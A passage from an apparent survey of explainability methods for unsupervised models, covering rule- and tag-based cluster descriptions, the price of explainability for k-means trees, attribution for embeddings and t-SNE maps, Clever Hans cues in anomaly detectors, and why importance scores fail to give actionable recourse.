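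In a small user study, 12 computer science students or graduates rated explanations from 1 to 7 without knowing which method had produced them. The mean ratings were 5.92 for Cluster-Explorer, 3.71 for SkopeRules, 3.42 for the decision tree and 1.7 for describing each cluster by a central case. The participants saw each rule's coverage and error rate next to it, and several cited those figures to explain their ratings. These participants, who were familiar with data analysis, preferred Cluster-Explorer's rules, but the study doesn't show that they understood the clusters better, since nobody asked them to predict where a new case would go.

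A rule can also describe a cluster perfectly without explaining why the algorithm formed it. In the shop, "spends between 40 and 80 euros" and "buys from more than three categories" both apply to every member of C and to nobody else. Each rule has a coverage of 1, no separation error and a single condition, so the two score the same on all three measures. K-means used both features, and it places the new customer in A even though she satisfies the rule about categories.

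### Tags

Downey and Ravi's basic description of a cluster is a set of tags such that every member has at least one of them. Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard, so they either use an exact optimisation program or repeatedly add the tag that covers the most members not yet covered. A longer version gives two separate sets, and every member must have a tag from each. For instance, every image contains a baby or a dog, and also a car or a house. Both versions are model-agnostic, since they need only the tags and the list of members.

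The definition favors short descriptions, even uninformative ones. Downey and Ravi clustered 173 college majors and tagged each major as above or below the median on various features. For the largest cluster, the exact program returned the two tags "earnings premium below the median" and "earnings premium above the median", which together cover every major in the dataset. They then changed the program so it could not use both tags from such a pair.

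This solved only part of the problem, because the definition does not penalise a tag that members of other clusters share. After the change, the description of the second cluster was "total number of graduates above the median", which, according to the paper's figures, is also true of every major in the third cluster. Cluster-Explorer's separation error would have detected this overlap.

A description can also mislead if its tags are wrong. Some of the tags for the largest cluster concern the number of graduates in the top quarter of their class, and Downey and Ravi infer that the majors in that cluster are less demanding. But the dataset they describe has no column for class rank, and the tags appear to come from the columns for the 25th and 75th percentiles of salary. An academic adviser who used the descriptions, as they propose, would pass on this mistake.

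### What it costs to force k-means into a tree

A decision tree is also a set of rules, one for each path from the top to a leaf. In *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering*, Dasgupta, Frost and colleagues (2020) asked how much worse a clustering becomes if a small tree has to define it. Their threshold tree compares one feature with one number at each branch and has k leaves, one for each cluster.

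The method starts from the centres of an ordinary clustering. As Hu and colleagues describe it, each branch uses the cut that separates the fewest cases from their centres, and the tree is complete when it has k leaves. The method is not model-agnostic, because it needs the centres and measures success by the k-means or k-medians objective. An ordinary decision tree trained on the cluster labels works with any clustering algorithm but has no comparable guarantee.

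The tree may cost something because its cuts are horizontal or vertical, while the borders of k-means usually slant. The shop's six customers are far enough apart for a threshold tree to reproduce A, B and C exactly. If the shop had many customers close to both sides of the slanted border between A and C, a tree with three leaves would have to put some of them in the wrong cluster. The total squared distance would rise. The price of explainability is the cost of the best tree divided by the cost of the best unrestricted clustering, for the dataset where this ratio is highest. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) gives the formal definition as

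PoE(k) = max (optimal explainable cost / optimal cost)

where the maximum runs over all datasets.

For two clusters, Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a single cut can always keep the k-means cost within four times the optimum. For larger k, according to the summary in *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021), they showed that the worst-case ratio to the optimal cost grows at least in proportion to log k and at most in proportion to k². *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) lowered the upper bound to order k ln ln k, close to a lower bound of order k. Since ln ln k is below 2 for 1,000 clusters, the worst-case ratio is almost proportional to the number of clusters.

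Trees come much closer to the optimum for k-medians, which minimises the sum of plain distances instead of squared ones. The same 2023 paper proves that the best tree's total distance is at most 1 + H times the lowest total possible without a tree, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1). This limit is 2.5 for three clusters and about 3.8 for ten. These figures are for the least favourable data. A shop can compute the actual ratio for its own customers, and for the six in the example it is 1.

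Several variants match the original clustering more closely by making the tree less simple. Hu and colleagues describe trees with more than k leaves, so that a cluster may need several rules. They also describe a method that removes the fewest cases necessary for a tree to match the rest exactly. Argov and Wagner (2025), in *SpEx*, mention that trees with slanted cuts can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, though they consider such trees arguably less explainable. In the shop example, the cut between A and C would be "four times spending in tens of euros, plus three times the number of categories, is more than 26.5", which few customers would find helpful.

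If the shop replaces k-means with a threshold tree, the path to a customer's leaf is the exact reason for her assignment, though the clustering may be worse. If it keeps k-means and uses the tree only to explain her assignment, the tree is a surrogate, and its explanation may be wrong for her.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A language model can describe the differences between clusters in ordinary prose. In *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026), the user draws a line around a group of points on a plot, and GPT-5-mini describes how the selected cases differ from the rest. The tool is model-agnostic, but its descriptions don't show which features an algorithm relied on.

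Buchmüller and colleagues compared three kinds of model input on four datasets: summary statistics such as means and ranges, a 20 per cent sample of the raw data, and all of the raw data. They checked the model's text against statistics they had computed and against earlier analyses by people.

Summary statistics worked best. With them, the model correctly reported that 57 per cent of bank customers without a housing loan opened a deposit account, compared with 36.6 per cent of those with a loan. With the sample of raw data, it missed this difference. For another group of bank customers, it gave −1 as the value of a feature whose mean was 0.36, and in one of three trials it left out the account balance, which clearly separated the group. It also tended to replace figures with phrases such as "much more common". The full data produced richer descriptions but exceeded the model's input limit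 for two of the four datasets.

One group of penguins contained several species, but the model did not detect this from any of the three inputs, even with correct statistics. Means and ranges can hide such a mixture.

The evaluation was qualitative and gives no error rate. GPT-5-mini is a small model that newer ones have surpassed, so its mistakes with raw data may no longer be typical. It is still safer to compute the figures with ordinary software and leave only the wording to the model, because a reader can then check every number in the description against its source.

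## Explaining embeddings and anomaly scores

Embeddings are harder to explain than clusters. SHAP, LIME and similar methods explain one number at a time, and an embedding has hundreds of unnamed numbers. An anomaly score is already a single number, so the standard methods work on it directly, but a detector can flag the right cases because of the wrong features.

### Turning an embedding into one number

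Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, explain a similarity instead of a coordinate. Let f be the model that produces the embeddings and x the case. For any altered copy x̃ of the case, they compute

gₓ(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Since f(x) stays fixed, gₓ returns one number for each altered copy, and SHAP or another attribution method can treat that number like the output of a classifier. A feature gets a high score if altering it makes the copy's embedding much less similar to the original's.

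For example, suppose a model takes a customer's spending s and number of categories c, both measured from the average, and turns them into the embedding (s + c, s − c). A customer with s = 2 and c = 1 gets (3, 1). The inner product of her embedding with that of an altered copy is 3(s + c) + (s − c), or 4s + 2c, where s and c are the copy's values. This is zero for an average customer, so relative to that baseline her spending contributes 8 and her categories 2. These add up to 10, the squared length of her embedding (3² + 1²). Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the scores add up to this squared length, minus a constant, if the attribution method is linear and distributes the whole output among the features. Shapley values meet both conditions.

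If a second training run produced the same embeddings with the coordinates swapped or rotated, the scores would not change, because every inner product would stay the same. Shifting the embeddings does change them. Adding 10 to every customer's second coordinate leaves the distances between customers unchanged, so k-means would form the same clusters, but the contributions of spending and categories become 28 and −8. An analyst who wants to cluster the embeddings should therefore subtract the average embedding first.

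Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on three models. Two were autoencoders, one for handwritten digits and one for heartbeats. In an autoencoder, an encoder compresses a case into an embedding and a decoder reconstructs the case from that embedding. The third, SimCLR, learns to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same photograph. Replacing the most important pixels or time steps with neutral values moved the embedding much further than replacing random ones.

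Integrated Gradients gave the best results for all three models. It moves from a neutral baseline to the case in small steps and adds up each feature's effect along the way. This requires the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to tiny changes in the input, and computing them usually requires access to the model's internals. The approach is fully model-agnostic when used with LIME or Kernel SHAP instead.

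The scores can also be used to compare models. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three autoencoders on the same images of digits, one to copy the image, one to remove noise from it and one to fill in a missing part, along with a classifier that names the digit. The correlation between the importance maps of any two networks was only 0.31 to 0.44, and they conclude that the embeddings are not interchangeable. But their tables include no comparison of two networks trained for the same task from different random starting weights, so the task may not account for all of the disagreement.

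Disentangled autoencoders are meant to give each coordinate a separate meaning, such as a shape's position or its size, so each might be explained on its own, without the similarity. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained 120 of them on each of two image datasets and selected the one whose coordinates overlapped least in the pixels they depended on. Its importance maps were still hard to interpret. One coordinate depended on the inside of a square in one image and only on the edges in a similar image. Stronger disentanglement slightly reduced the overlap between coordinates on one dataset and increased it on the other. This makes sense, because a shape's edges reveal both its position and its size, so both coordinates can depend on the same pixels.

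### Influential training examples

Crabbé and van der Schaar also rank training examples by their importance to an embedding. One way is to estimate how much the model's error on a case would rise if an example had been missing from the training data. Retraining without each example would take too long, so existing methods approximate the change using gradients. In an autoencoder, the error depends on both the encoder and the decoder, but analysts usually keep only the encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore count only the effect that passes through the encoder's parameters. This method does not work for SimCLR, whose training error is computed on pairs of images rather than single images.

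The alternative uses only the embeddings to find the training examples closest to the case, or the weighted mixture of examples that best reproduces its embedding. In the experiments, the highest-ranked examples had the same true label as the case far more often than the lowest-ranked ones, although the models had never received the labels. The embedding-based rankings usually did better on this test than the error-based ones, but they measure how closely an example resembles the case, not how much it influenced the model. If the training data contain ten near-copies of a case, all ten rank highly, but deleting any one of them would hardly change the model.

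### Choosing what to compare with

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, object that these feature scores compare a case only with itself. A doctor may not care which pixels keep an X-ray's embedding where it is, but may want to know why it is close to the embeddings of abnormal X-rays. In their method, COCOA, the analyst chooses a corpus, the cases to compare with, and a foil, the cases to contrast them with. The number to explain is

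γ(x) = average cos(f(x), f(corpus case)) − average cos(f(x), f(foil case))

Here cos is the inner product divided by the product of the two embeddings' lengths, so making an embedding longer does not by itself raise the similarity. The shop's customer asked the same kind of question when she wanted to know why she was in A and not B.

To test the scores, Lin and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked pixels step by step. At each step, a classifier used the embeddings to estimate the probability that the image belonged to the corpus's class. This probability should fall quickly if the ranking is good. With Integrated Gradients on bone X-rays, the average probability during the blurring was 0.33 for COCOA and 0.51 for the score of Crabbé and van der Schaar. On ordinary photographs, the difference was small (0.12 against 0.14).

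The comparison favours COCOA because its corpus already contains information about the class that the test measures. The X-ray embeddings, which gave the largest improvement, also came from a supervised classifier. The results therefore show that COCOA can be used to answer a more specific question, but not that the older score works badly for the question it was designed to address.

### Maps in two dimensions

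Analysts often compress data to two coordinates so that they can plot it. The most popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep similar cases close together, but the axes of the resulting map have no meaning of their own. A reader who sees a group of points must still find out what those cases have in common.

*VERA* (Poličar and Zupan, 2024) automates this search. The program divides each feature's values into intervals, outlines the areas of the map where values in each interval are concentrated, merges overlapping outlines and displays the most informative ones. In a user study, people interpreted maps about as accurately with these static pictures as with an interactive toolkit, and much faster. Because the program needs only the finished map and a table of features, it describes what the islands contain but doesn't show which features the mapping algorithm relied on.

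Jung, He and colleagues (2026), in *MEDALLION*, try to attribute each case's position to its features. t-SNE has no rule for placing an altered case, so they train a neural network f̂ to reproduce the finished map. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ ‖f̂(xᵢ) − zᵢ‖²

where zᵢ is the position of case i. They then apply Integrated Gradients to the network's horizontal and vertical outputs and add up the absolute scores. The network is a surrogate, like the classifiers that analysts train on cluster labels.

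They first tried this on a t-SNE map of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each. No true scores were available for t-SNE, so they compared their results with the pixels that matter to supervised digit classifiers. The table gives the average correlations. BIR and LIMEADE are earlier methods that fit a simple model around each case.

| Explanation of the map | Correlation with a neural-network classifier | Correlation with a random forest |
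|---|---|---|
| MEDALLION | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| BIR | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| LIMEADE | −0.02 | 0.04 |

The standard of comparison is questionable because t-SNE received no labels, so it need not rely on the pixels that help a classifier tell a 3 from an 8. The first comparison also applies Integrated Gradients to a neural network on both sides, so the scores may be similar for reasons unrelated to t-SNE.

Jung and colleagues next explained a t-SNE map of immune cells with 6,912 genes. The top ten genes for B cells included known markers such as CD79B and MS4A1. Known markers also ranked highly for natural killer cells, even though these cells did not form a separate cluster on the map. These rankings are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Integrated Gradients multiplies a gene's effect by the difference between its activity and a baseline. Very active genes therefore tend to score highly,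 and marker genes are usually very active in the cells they mark.

It is doubtful that an explanation of the copy also explains the map. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that a network can reproduce every position without using the features as the original algorithm did, just as both decision trees reproduced the shop's clusters but used the features differently from k-means. t-SNE also has no fixed function to copy, because a case's position depends on all the other cases. Running the algorithm again after changing one gene could therefore move many points. The trained network instead shows where the changed case would go if everything else stayed in place, which corresponds to reassigning in clustering.

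Meneses, Ortigossa and colleagues (2026), in *FADEx*, avoid altered cases by using real neighbours. For a case x at position y on the map, they take its nearest neighbours in the original data (about a tenth of the dataset) and fit a matrix J such that

y′ − y ≈ J(x′ − x)

for each neighbour x′ at position y′. Closer neighbours count more. They then decompose J into two perpendicular directions in feature space, v₁ and v₂, and the factors λ₁ and λ₂ by which the map stretches them, λ₁ being the larger. The importance of feature j is

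φⱼ = |v₁ⱼxⱼ| + (λ₂/λ₁)|v₂ⱼxⱼ|

The larger factor, λ₁, also measures distortion. The map stretches the neighbourhood if λ₁ is above 1 and shrinks it if λ₁ is below 1. Meneses and colleagues compared λ₁ with a simpler measure, the average distance to a point's neighbours on the map divided by the average distance in the data. Across seven datasets, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.37 to 0.92 for t-SNE and from 0.56 to 0.92 for UMAP. Measuring distortion is useful because explaining a point's position makes little sense if the position misrepresents the data.

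The best evidence for the importance scores comes from a test that reran the mapping algorithms. In a sample of about 560 handwritten digits, Meneses and colleagues removed the 15 pixels (out of 64) that FADEx ranked highest for the zeros, then reran UMAP and t-SNE. The zeros, which had formed a separate cluster, largely mixed with other digits. Removing the pixels that an earlier surrogate method, LXDR, ranked highest had a much smaller effect on the UMAP map. The results show that the mapping algorithms themselves depended on the pixels FADEx ranked highest, not just FADEx's matrix.

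The formula is flawed because multiplying by xⱼ makes a feature's score depend on where its zero is set. t-SNE normally uses only the distances between cases, so adding 100 to every case's value for a feature would change neither the map nor J, but it would make the feature look more important. If the features are standardised, a case with an average value for a feature always gives it a score of zero, even if a small change in that value would move the point a long way. The columns of J, which Meneses and colleagues also plot as arrows, do not have this problem. Each shows the direction and distance that a small increase in one feature would move the point.

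*Why Here and not There?* (Artelt, Schulz and Hammer, 2023) uses counterfactuals to give contrastive explanations of positions on a map. According to Meneses and colleagues, it is difficult to decide how far a point must move for a change to count as a counterfactual. Such methods also typically need a mapping algorithm that can place altered cases, which t-SNE can't do.

### Splitting an anomaly score

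Many anomaly detectors measure a distance, and a squared distance is a sum with one term per feature. Suppose the shop scores new customers by their squared distance to the nearest of its six original shoppers. A customer at (11, 5), who spends 110 euros and buys from five categories, is nearest to the shopper at (11, 2). Her score is 9, all of it from the number of categories, because the nearest shopper happens to spend the same amount. But two of the six shoppers also buy from five categories, so neither of her values is unusual on its own. Only the combination is new, and splitting the score by feature doesn't show this.

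*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar decomposition to three types of image anomaly detector. A kernel density estimator scores an image by a soft minimum of its squared distances to normal training images, so the closest ones count most. An autoencoder uses the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction. A deep one-class model uses the squared length of the image's embedding, which should be short for normal images.

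The deep model's score is a sum over embedding coordinates, not pixels, so the researchers trace it back with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output and works backwards through the network. Each unit passes its share of the score to the units below it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activity of unit j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the layer above, and R is a unit's share. If a unit with a share of 8 received 3 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 6 back to the first and 2 to the second. The shares that reach the pixels form a heatmap. LRP requires every weight and activity in the network, so it is not model-agnostic.

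Kauffmann and colleagues used photographs of manufactured products with the defects marked. They used cosine similarity to measure how well each heatmap matched the marked area, then subtracted the result from the detector's AUC. They call the difference the Clever Hans score, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's gestures. The table shows one product for each detector. The match is calculated from the published AUC and Clever Hans score, and the last column describes a single example.

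| Detector | Defect | AUC | Match with the defect | Highlighted area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Small holes in wood | 94.7% | 32.1% | Stripes in the grain |
| Autoencoder | Contamination in the middle of a bottle | 95.0% | 25.9% | Fine details near the edge |
| Deep one-class | Open zipper | 92.4% | 17.5% | Border between fabric and background |

A low match between the heatmap and the defect is only a warning sign, because the score depends partly on the defect's size. A heatmap spread evenly over the image would score 20 per cent if the defect covered 4 per cent of the image, but 50 per cent if it covered a quarter. The score also does not show whether the heatmap explains the detector correctly, so a bad explanation could make a good detector look bad.

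The researchers have a more convincing argument for two of the detectors, based on how they work. Most distances between images with thousands of pixels are almost equal, so the kernel density score is roughly the squared difference from the average normal image. Wood grain varies from board to board, so it contributes far more to this difference than a few holes do. An autoencoder may reconstruct a large smooth stain better than the fine details of an intact bottle, so the error is higher for the details. More training data would not necessarily fix either problem. In supervised learning, by contrast, such errors usually come from misleading correlations in the data.

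Averaging the three detectors' standardised scores gave a lower AUC than the deep model alone, but also a lower Clever Hans score. Kauffmann and colleagues therefore expected the average to generalise better, but they did not test it under changed conditions.

### What happens when the cue changes

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues tested changed conditions and extended the investigation to embeddings in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. For embeddings, they use BiLRP, a version of LRP that explains the similarity between two images. It applies LRP to each embedding coordinate in both images, multiplies the two heatmaps for every pair of pixels and adds up the results across coordinates. The output links areas of one image to the areas of the other that make the two embeddings similar.

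One of the models was PubMedCLIP, which produces embeddings of medical images. Using BiLRP, the researchers found that it gave similar embeddings to chest X-rays of two COVID-19 patients largely because both contained written annotations. According to BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on text from CLIP, the general model it is based on. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and text in an image often helps.

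SimCLR and a related model, BarlowTwins, used people as a cue. Both learn to match different crops of the same photograph, and they can often do this using only a person in the middle of the picture. In pairs of fish photographs, BiLRP linked the people in one picture to the people in the other and gave almost no weight to the fish.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and compared how accurate they were on the original test images and when the cue no longer helped. For anomaly detection, they changed the program that shrinks the photographs. The table gives accuracy for the first four models and F1 for the two detectors.

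| Model | Cue | Changed condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | Written annotations | Only X-rays from the more varied of two sources | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP | Logo on pictures of trucks | The same logo on every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | People in pictures of fish | Only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| BarlowTwins | People in pictures of fish | Only pictures with people, classes rebalanced | 83.1% | 75.6% |
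| D2Neighbors | Very fine detail | Smoother shrinking of the image | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| PatchCore | Very fine detail | Smoother shrinking of the image | 0.92 | 0.85 |

D2Neighbors scores an image by its distance to the most similar normal images. Its heatmaps mostly covered the defects, but part of the score came from the background. To find out why, the researchers rewrote each image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns and applied LRP to those. The background contribution came mainly from the finest patterns. A smoother method of shrinking the images improves them by removing these patterns, but it also lowers all anomaly scores, and the share of defective products that the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. Setting a new threshold might recover some of the missed detections, but a factory would first have to notice the problem.

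The truck result is the clearest of the six. When every picture had the logo, a supervised network lost only 0.6 percentage points, while CLIP lost 4.5. For the fish, the supervised network lost 2 points, so harder pictures probably explain some of the decline. Subtracting those 2 points leaves a decline of 5.5 points for BarlowTwins but only 1.6 for SimCLR.

The COVID-19 result is the weakest. All the X-rays of infected patients came from one source, while nearly all the training X-rays of other patients came from another. A classifier could therefore have learned to recognise the source from any embedding that preserved traces of it. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 40 per cent for the more varied source, but that is only about ten of the 25 uninfected patients from there in the test set. BiLRP shows that annotations made some of the X-rays similar, but we can't tell how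 much of the drop in accuracy they caused.

### What a model-agnostic method would have found

A model-agnostic method could have detected the text cue. An analyst could cover one part of an X-ray at a time and measure how much its similarity to a second X-ray falls. COCOA does something similar if the second X-ray serves as the corpus and the attribution method works by hiding pixels. Finding which area of one image matches which area of the other takes more work. If the analyst divides each image into 49 squares, they have 2,401 pairs to cover, whereas BiLRP needs one backward pass per embedding coordinate for each image. Covering squares also creates unnatural images, and the embedding may respond to the cover itself.

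The choice of features mattered more than access to the model in revealing that D2Neighbors relies on fine detail. Covering squares of the image would probably have missed this reliance, because the detail is spread over the whole image, but LRP on pixels missed it too. The researchers found it only when they switched from pixels to wave patterns, and a model-agnostic method could make the same switch by removing the patterns one group at a time.

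Some of the most persuasive evidence was model-agnostic. Adding a logo to every picture and counting errors requires no knowledge of CLIP's weights, but it does require a reason to suspect logos, which BiLRP provided. Comparing accuracy between the two sources of X-rays would also have exposed a problem, if the analyst knew where each image came from.

### Repairing a model and advising a person

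These explanations helped people who were able to change the model. In the 2024 study, Kauffmann and colleagues blurred the images before giving them to D2Neighbors, which raised its F1 under the changed shrinking method from 0.80 to 0.93. They also removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most to text. This raised its accuracy on trucks with the added logo from 80.5 to 85.0 per cent, the level it had reached without the logo. Only the second repair required access to the network.

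A patient whose X-ray resembles those of COVID-19 patients because of a note in the corner can't make such repairs. She could use the heatmap to challenge the result, but it contains no advice about her health. The shop's unusual customer at (11, 5) has a similar problem. Buying from three fewer categories would bring her anomaly score to zero. Spending 40 euros less would too, because she would then match the shopper at (7, 5), but the explanation attributes her score entirely to the number of categories.

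## Why an importance score does not tell a person what to do

The shop's customer, who spends 30 euros a month and buys from four categories, wants to move from cluster A to cluster B, whose members receive premium offers. The analyst can correctly tell her that her L2PC is 67 per cent for spending and 33 per cent for the number of categories, but she still won't know what to do.

Spagnol and colleagues use this problem to justify developing counterfactual explanations for clusters. They write that existing methods mainly identify associations between features and clusters, and that these associations "lack actionable insights". Their example is also a customer who wants premium offers and might get them by buying wine from the company's own store instead of a local winery. But the claim takes up a single clause of their introduction. They support it with two references to work on supervised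 models, and they did no user study. The argument behind it probably runs as follows:

1. To act, a person needs to know which feature to change (one she can change), in which direction, by how much, and which cluster she would end up in.
2. An importance score is one number, averaged over many altered versions of a case.
3. People who need quite different changes can have the same average, so nobody can work out the right advice from the score alone.

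### What the average leaves out

The 67 per cent summarises six trials. Spending 10 or 30 euros left the customer in A, 50 or 70 moved her to C, and 90 or 110 moved her to B. These results are useful as advice because they show that 90 euros would be enough to move her to B. The score only counts the four trials out of six in which she left A, so it omits the direction and the threshold. The analyst could report the destinations separately, as 33 per cent for C and 33 per cent for B, but this would still omit the threshold.

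The L2PC score also does not reflect how close she is to the border. Because L2PC replaces her spending, the amount she actually spends affects the score only by determining which cluster she starts in. Everyone in A who buys from four categories therefore gets 67 per cent. For them, the border with C is at 36.25 euros, so a customer who spends 36 euros needs to spend just over 25 cents more to cross it, while one who spends 10 euros needs to spend over 26 euros more.

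Other importance scores also average a model's outputs. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) considers scores that meet two conditions, for continuous models whose features range from 0 to 1. The score must be linear in the model, so that the score for a sum of two models is the sum of their scores, and small changes in the model's outputs must change the score only slightly. Any such score is an integral of the model's outputs, which amounts to a weighted average in which some weights may be negative.

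The gradient is an exception because it measures the slope at a single point and so gives a direction. Two models can have almost the same outputs but very different slopes. The gradient is useless for hard labels, though, because they stay constant until the case crosses a border.

The shop's customer needs to know which cluster to aim for and how much more to spend. If she is told only to spend more, she might go up to 50 euros and end up in cluster C, paying 20 euros more a month without getting the premium offers. A rejected loan applicant, by contrast, doesn't need to be told which outcome to aim for, because the only alternative to rejection is acceptance. If a higher income always helps and reapplying is free, she may not need an exact amount either.

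For supervised models, the list of requirements may be too short. Fernandes Machado and Huang (2026), in *From Explaining to Enabling*, add that the outcome must be likely to match the prediction. In one of their examples from insurance pricing, a policyholder could move her belongings to the upper floors to protect them from floods. This would lower her predicted loss ratio, a measure of how costly her claims will be, from 0.46 to 0.31. But the upper bound of the new prediction, at 80 per cent confidence, is 0.56, which is higher than her original prediction. In their data on drivers, at most 3.8 per cent of the recommendations from any of four methods were reliable by this standard.

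This requirement matters less for clusters. A customer who buys from four categories and spends 84 euros is in B as long as the shop keeps its assignment rule, because the rule doesn't predict a later event that could turn out differently.

### Positive and negative scores

SHAP values have a sign, which looks like a direction. For membership of B, the calculation starts from the average of 33 per cent (two of the six shoppers are in B) and ends at zero, because the customer is not in B. Her spending accounts for −33 percentage points and her number of categories for 0. She learns that her spending keeps her out of B, which is more than she learned from L2PC.

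The sign of a score doesn't show whether she should spend more or less. Her spending and her number of categories each score −17 for membership of C. Another customer, who also buys from four categories but spends 90 euros and so belongs to B, has the same two scores for C. To reach C, the first customer would have to spend at least 6.25 euros more, and the second at least 6.25 euros less. A negative score means that a feature's present value makes membership less likely than it is on average, and that value could be too low or too high.

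A score of zero also doesn't mean that a feature is irrelevant to the route. The customer's number of categories scores 0 for B, but if she bought from two categories instead of four, the spending she needs for B would fall from 83.75 to 68.75 euros. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that attribution methods break a prediction down into contributions "instead of constructing alternative inputs". Fernandes Machado and Huang add that SHAP and LIME aren't limited to features the person controls.

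Unlike SHAP, LIME fits a line near the case, and the line's slope shows which way to change a feature. But the line may be a poor guide further away. Wachter and colleagues show this with a wavy curve that gives a person's score for each value of a single feature. She wants a score of −10 or lower, and she could reach −10 at a value of 2.15. They fit four straight lines around her present position, each over a different range. The line that is exact at her position predicts a score of −10 at a value of −2.5, where her actual score would be 91.5. Another predicts it near 0.9, which is close to a peak in the curve. The other two are flat, so they predict that changing the feature would not change her score.

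### Associations that do give advice

The claim that associations lack actionable insight is too broad, because some methods that use only the assignment rule do show thresholds. Scholbeck and colleagues plot a case's cluster against one feature, and from such a curve the customer can see that she needs to spend more than 83.75 euros to reach cluster B. Spagnol and colleagues cite the later version of the paper that introduced these curves as one that merely identifies associations.

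The main weakness of such a curve is that it changes only one feature at a time. Suppose the customer can afford at most 70 euros a month. Judging by her spending curve, B seems out of reach, and her curve for categories never enters B. But if she spent 70 euros and bought from two categories, she would be in B. To find this combination, the analyst has to vary both features together, and with ten features there are already 45 pairs to check.

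Rules can also provide all four pieces of information, though not always accurately. The decision tree that copies the shop's clusters using only spending puts everyone above 80 euros in B. If the customer follows this rule and spends 82 euros without changing her number of categories, k-means will put her in C.

So the problem is mostly the averaging and less the use of associations, though associations have a further limit. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes what profile would have led to the desired result from what actions would have produced that profile. A curve can be used to answer only the first question, because the second requires knowing how an action affects the person's other features.

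### A direction for everyone, without jumps

Two theorems suggest that designing a better score is not enough to solve the problem. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove one of them in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*. They consider any method that gives each person one number per feature and require it to have two properties.

The first is recourse sensitivity. Let T(x) be the set of changed cases that a person with features x could reach and that would satisfy her. If this set isn't empty, her scores φ(x) must point towards a member of it:

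φ(x) = α(y − x) for some α > 0 and some y in T(x)

This requirement is lenient because α can be any positive number, so the scores have to give the right direction but not the amount. The second property is robustness, which here means that φ is continuous, so very similar people get very similar scores.

The theorem states that, for any goal of a certain kind, there is a continuous model for which no method has both properties. The goal must depend only on the model's output before and after the change. There must be some outputs that would dissatisfy the person if she stayed put but that she could improve enough by moving. The feature space must also contain a line segment that is longer than the distance she can move and along which her constraints allow movement.

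Three clusters on a line show why the properties conflict. Suppose the shop clusters its customers by spending alone, with borders at 40 and 80 euros, and gives discounts to the low and high spenders but not to the middle cluster. A customer in the middle cluster wants to leave it and can change her spending by at most 25 euros. At 45 euros she can only leave by spending less, so her score must be negative. At 75 euros she can only leave by spending more, so it must be positive. A continuous score that goes from negative to positive has to pass through zero, here somewhere between 55 and 65 euros. A customer in that range could leave by spending either less or more, but a score of zero indicates neither.

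Advice to take the nearest exit avoids the zero but changes abruptly at the midpoint. A customer who spends 59 euros would be advised to spend 19 less, while one who spends 61 would be advised to spend 19 more. If customers could change their spending by only 15 euros, the conflict would disappear, because nobody between 55 and 65 could leave and a score of zero would mislead no one.

Existing methods either are discontinuous or sometimes give no useful direction. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of a case, is always continuous, so it must sometimes give no useful direction. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) proves that methods that remove features, such as SHAP, are also continuous if the model is smooth enough, although their scores can still change quickly where the model is steep.

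Fokkema and colleagues demonstrate the problem using an automatic check that accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. One rejected picture would have passed if the background had been darker. But SHAP gave every pixel the same tiny negative score, one version of LIME gave them all the same large positive score, and the gradient methods gave them all zero.

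The theorem applies to counterfactual explanations as well as importance scores, because the difference between a counterfactual and the original case is also one number per feature. Counterfactuals that minimise the distance always point in a useful direction, but they give up continuity. Fokkema and colleagues consider this the better choice when the aim is to help people act. They also suggest showing a person several options at once, which in the example would mean telling everyone near 60 euros about both exits. This seems a good solution, since a jump between two pieces of advice that both work harms nobody.

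Whether the conflict arises for clusters depends on what the person wants and on the algorithm. Fokkema and colleagues prove that both properties are possible if the person can change every feature freely and the set of satisfactory cases is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. A k-means cluster occupies a Voronoi cell, which is convex. If a customer wants to join B in particular, the advice to move towards the nearest point of B is therefore reliable and never jumps. The conflict returns if she only wants to leave her own cluster, as in the discount example.

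With some clustering algorithms, a feature's importance score may not tell a person which way to change that feature, even if she has chosen the cluster she wants to join. DBSCAN, for example, can find a dense cluster surrounded by a ring-shaped one. A person at the centre who wants to join the ring can go in any direction, and people on either side of her need opposite advice. A Gaussian mixture can produce a similar arrangement when a narrow component sits inside a wide one.

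### Guessing what a change would do

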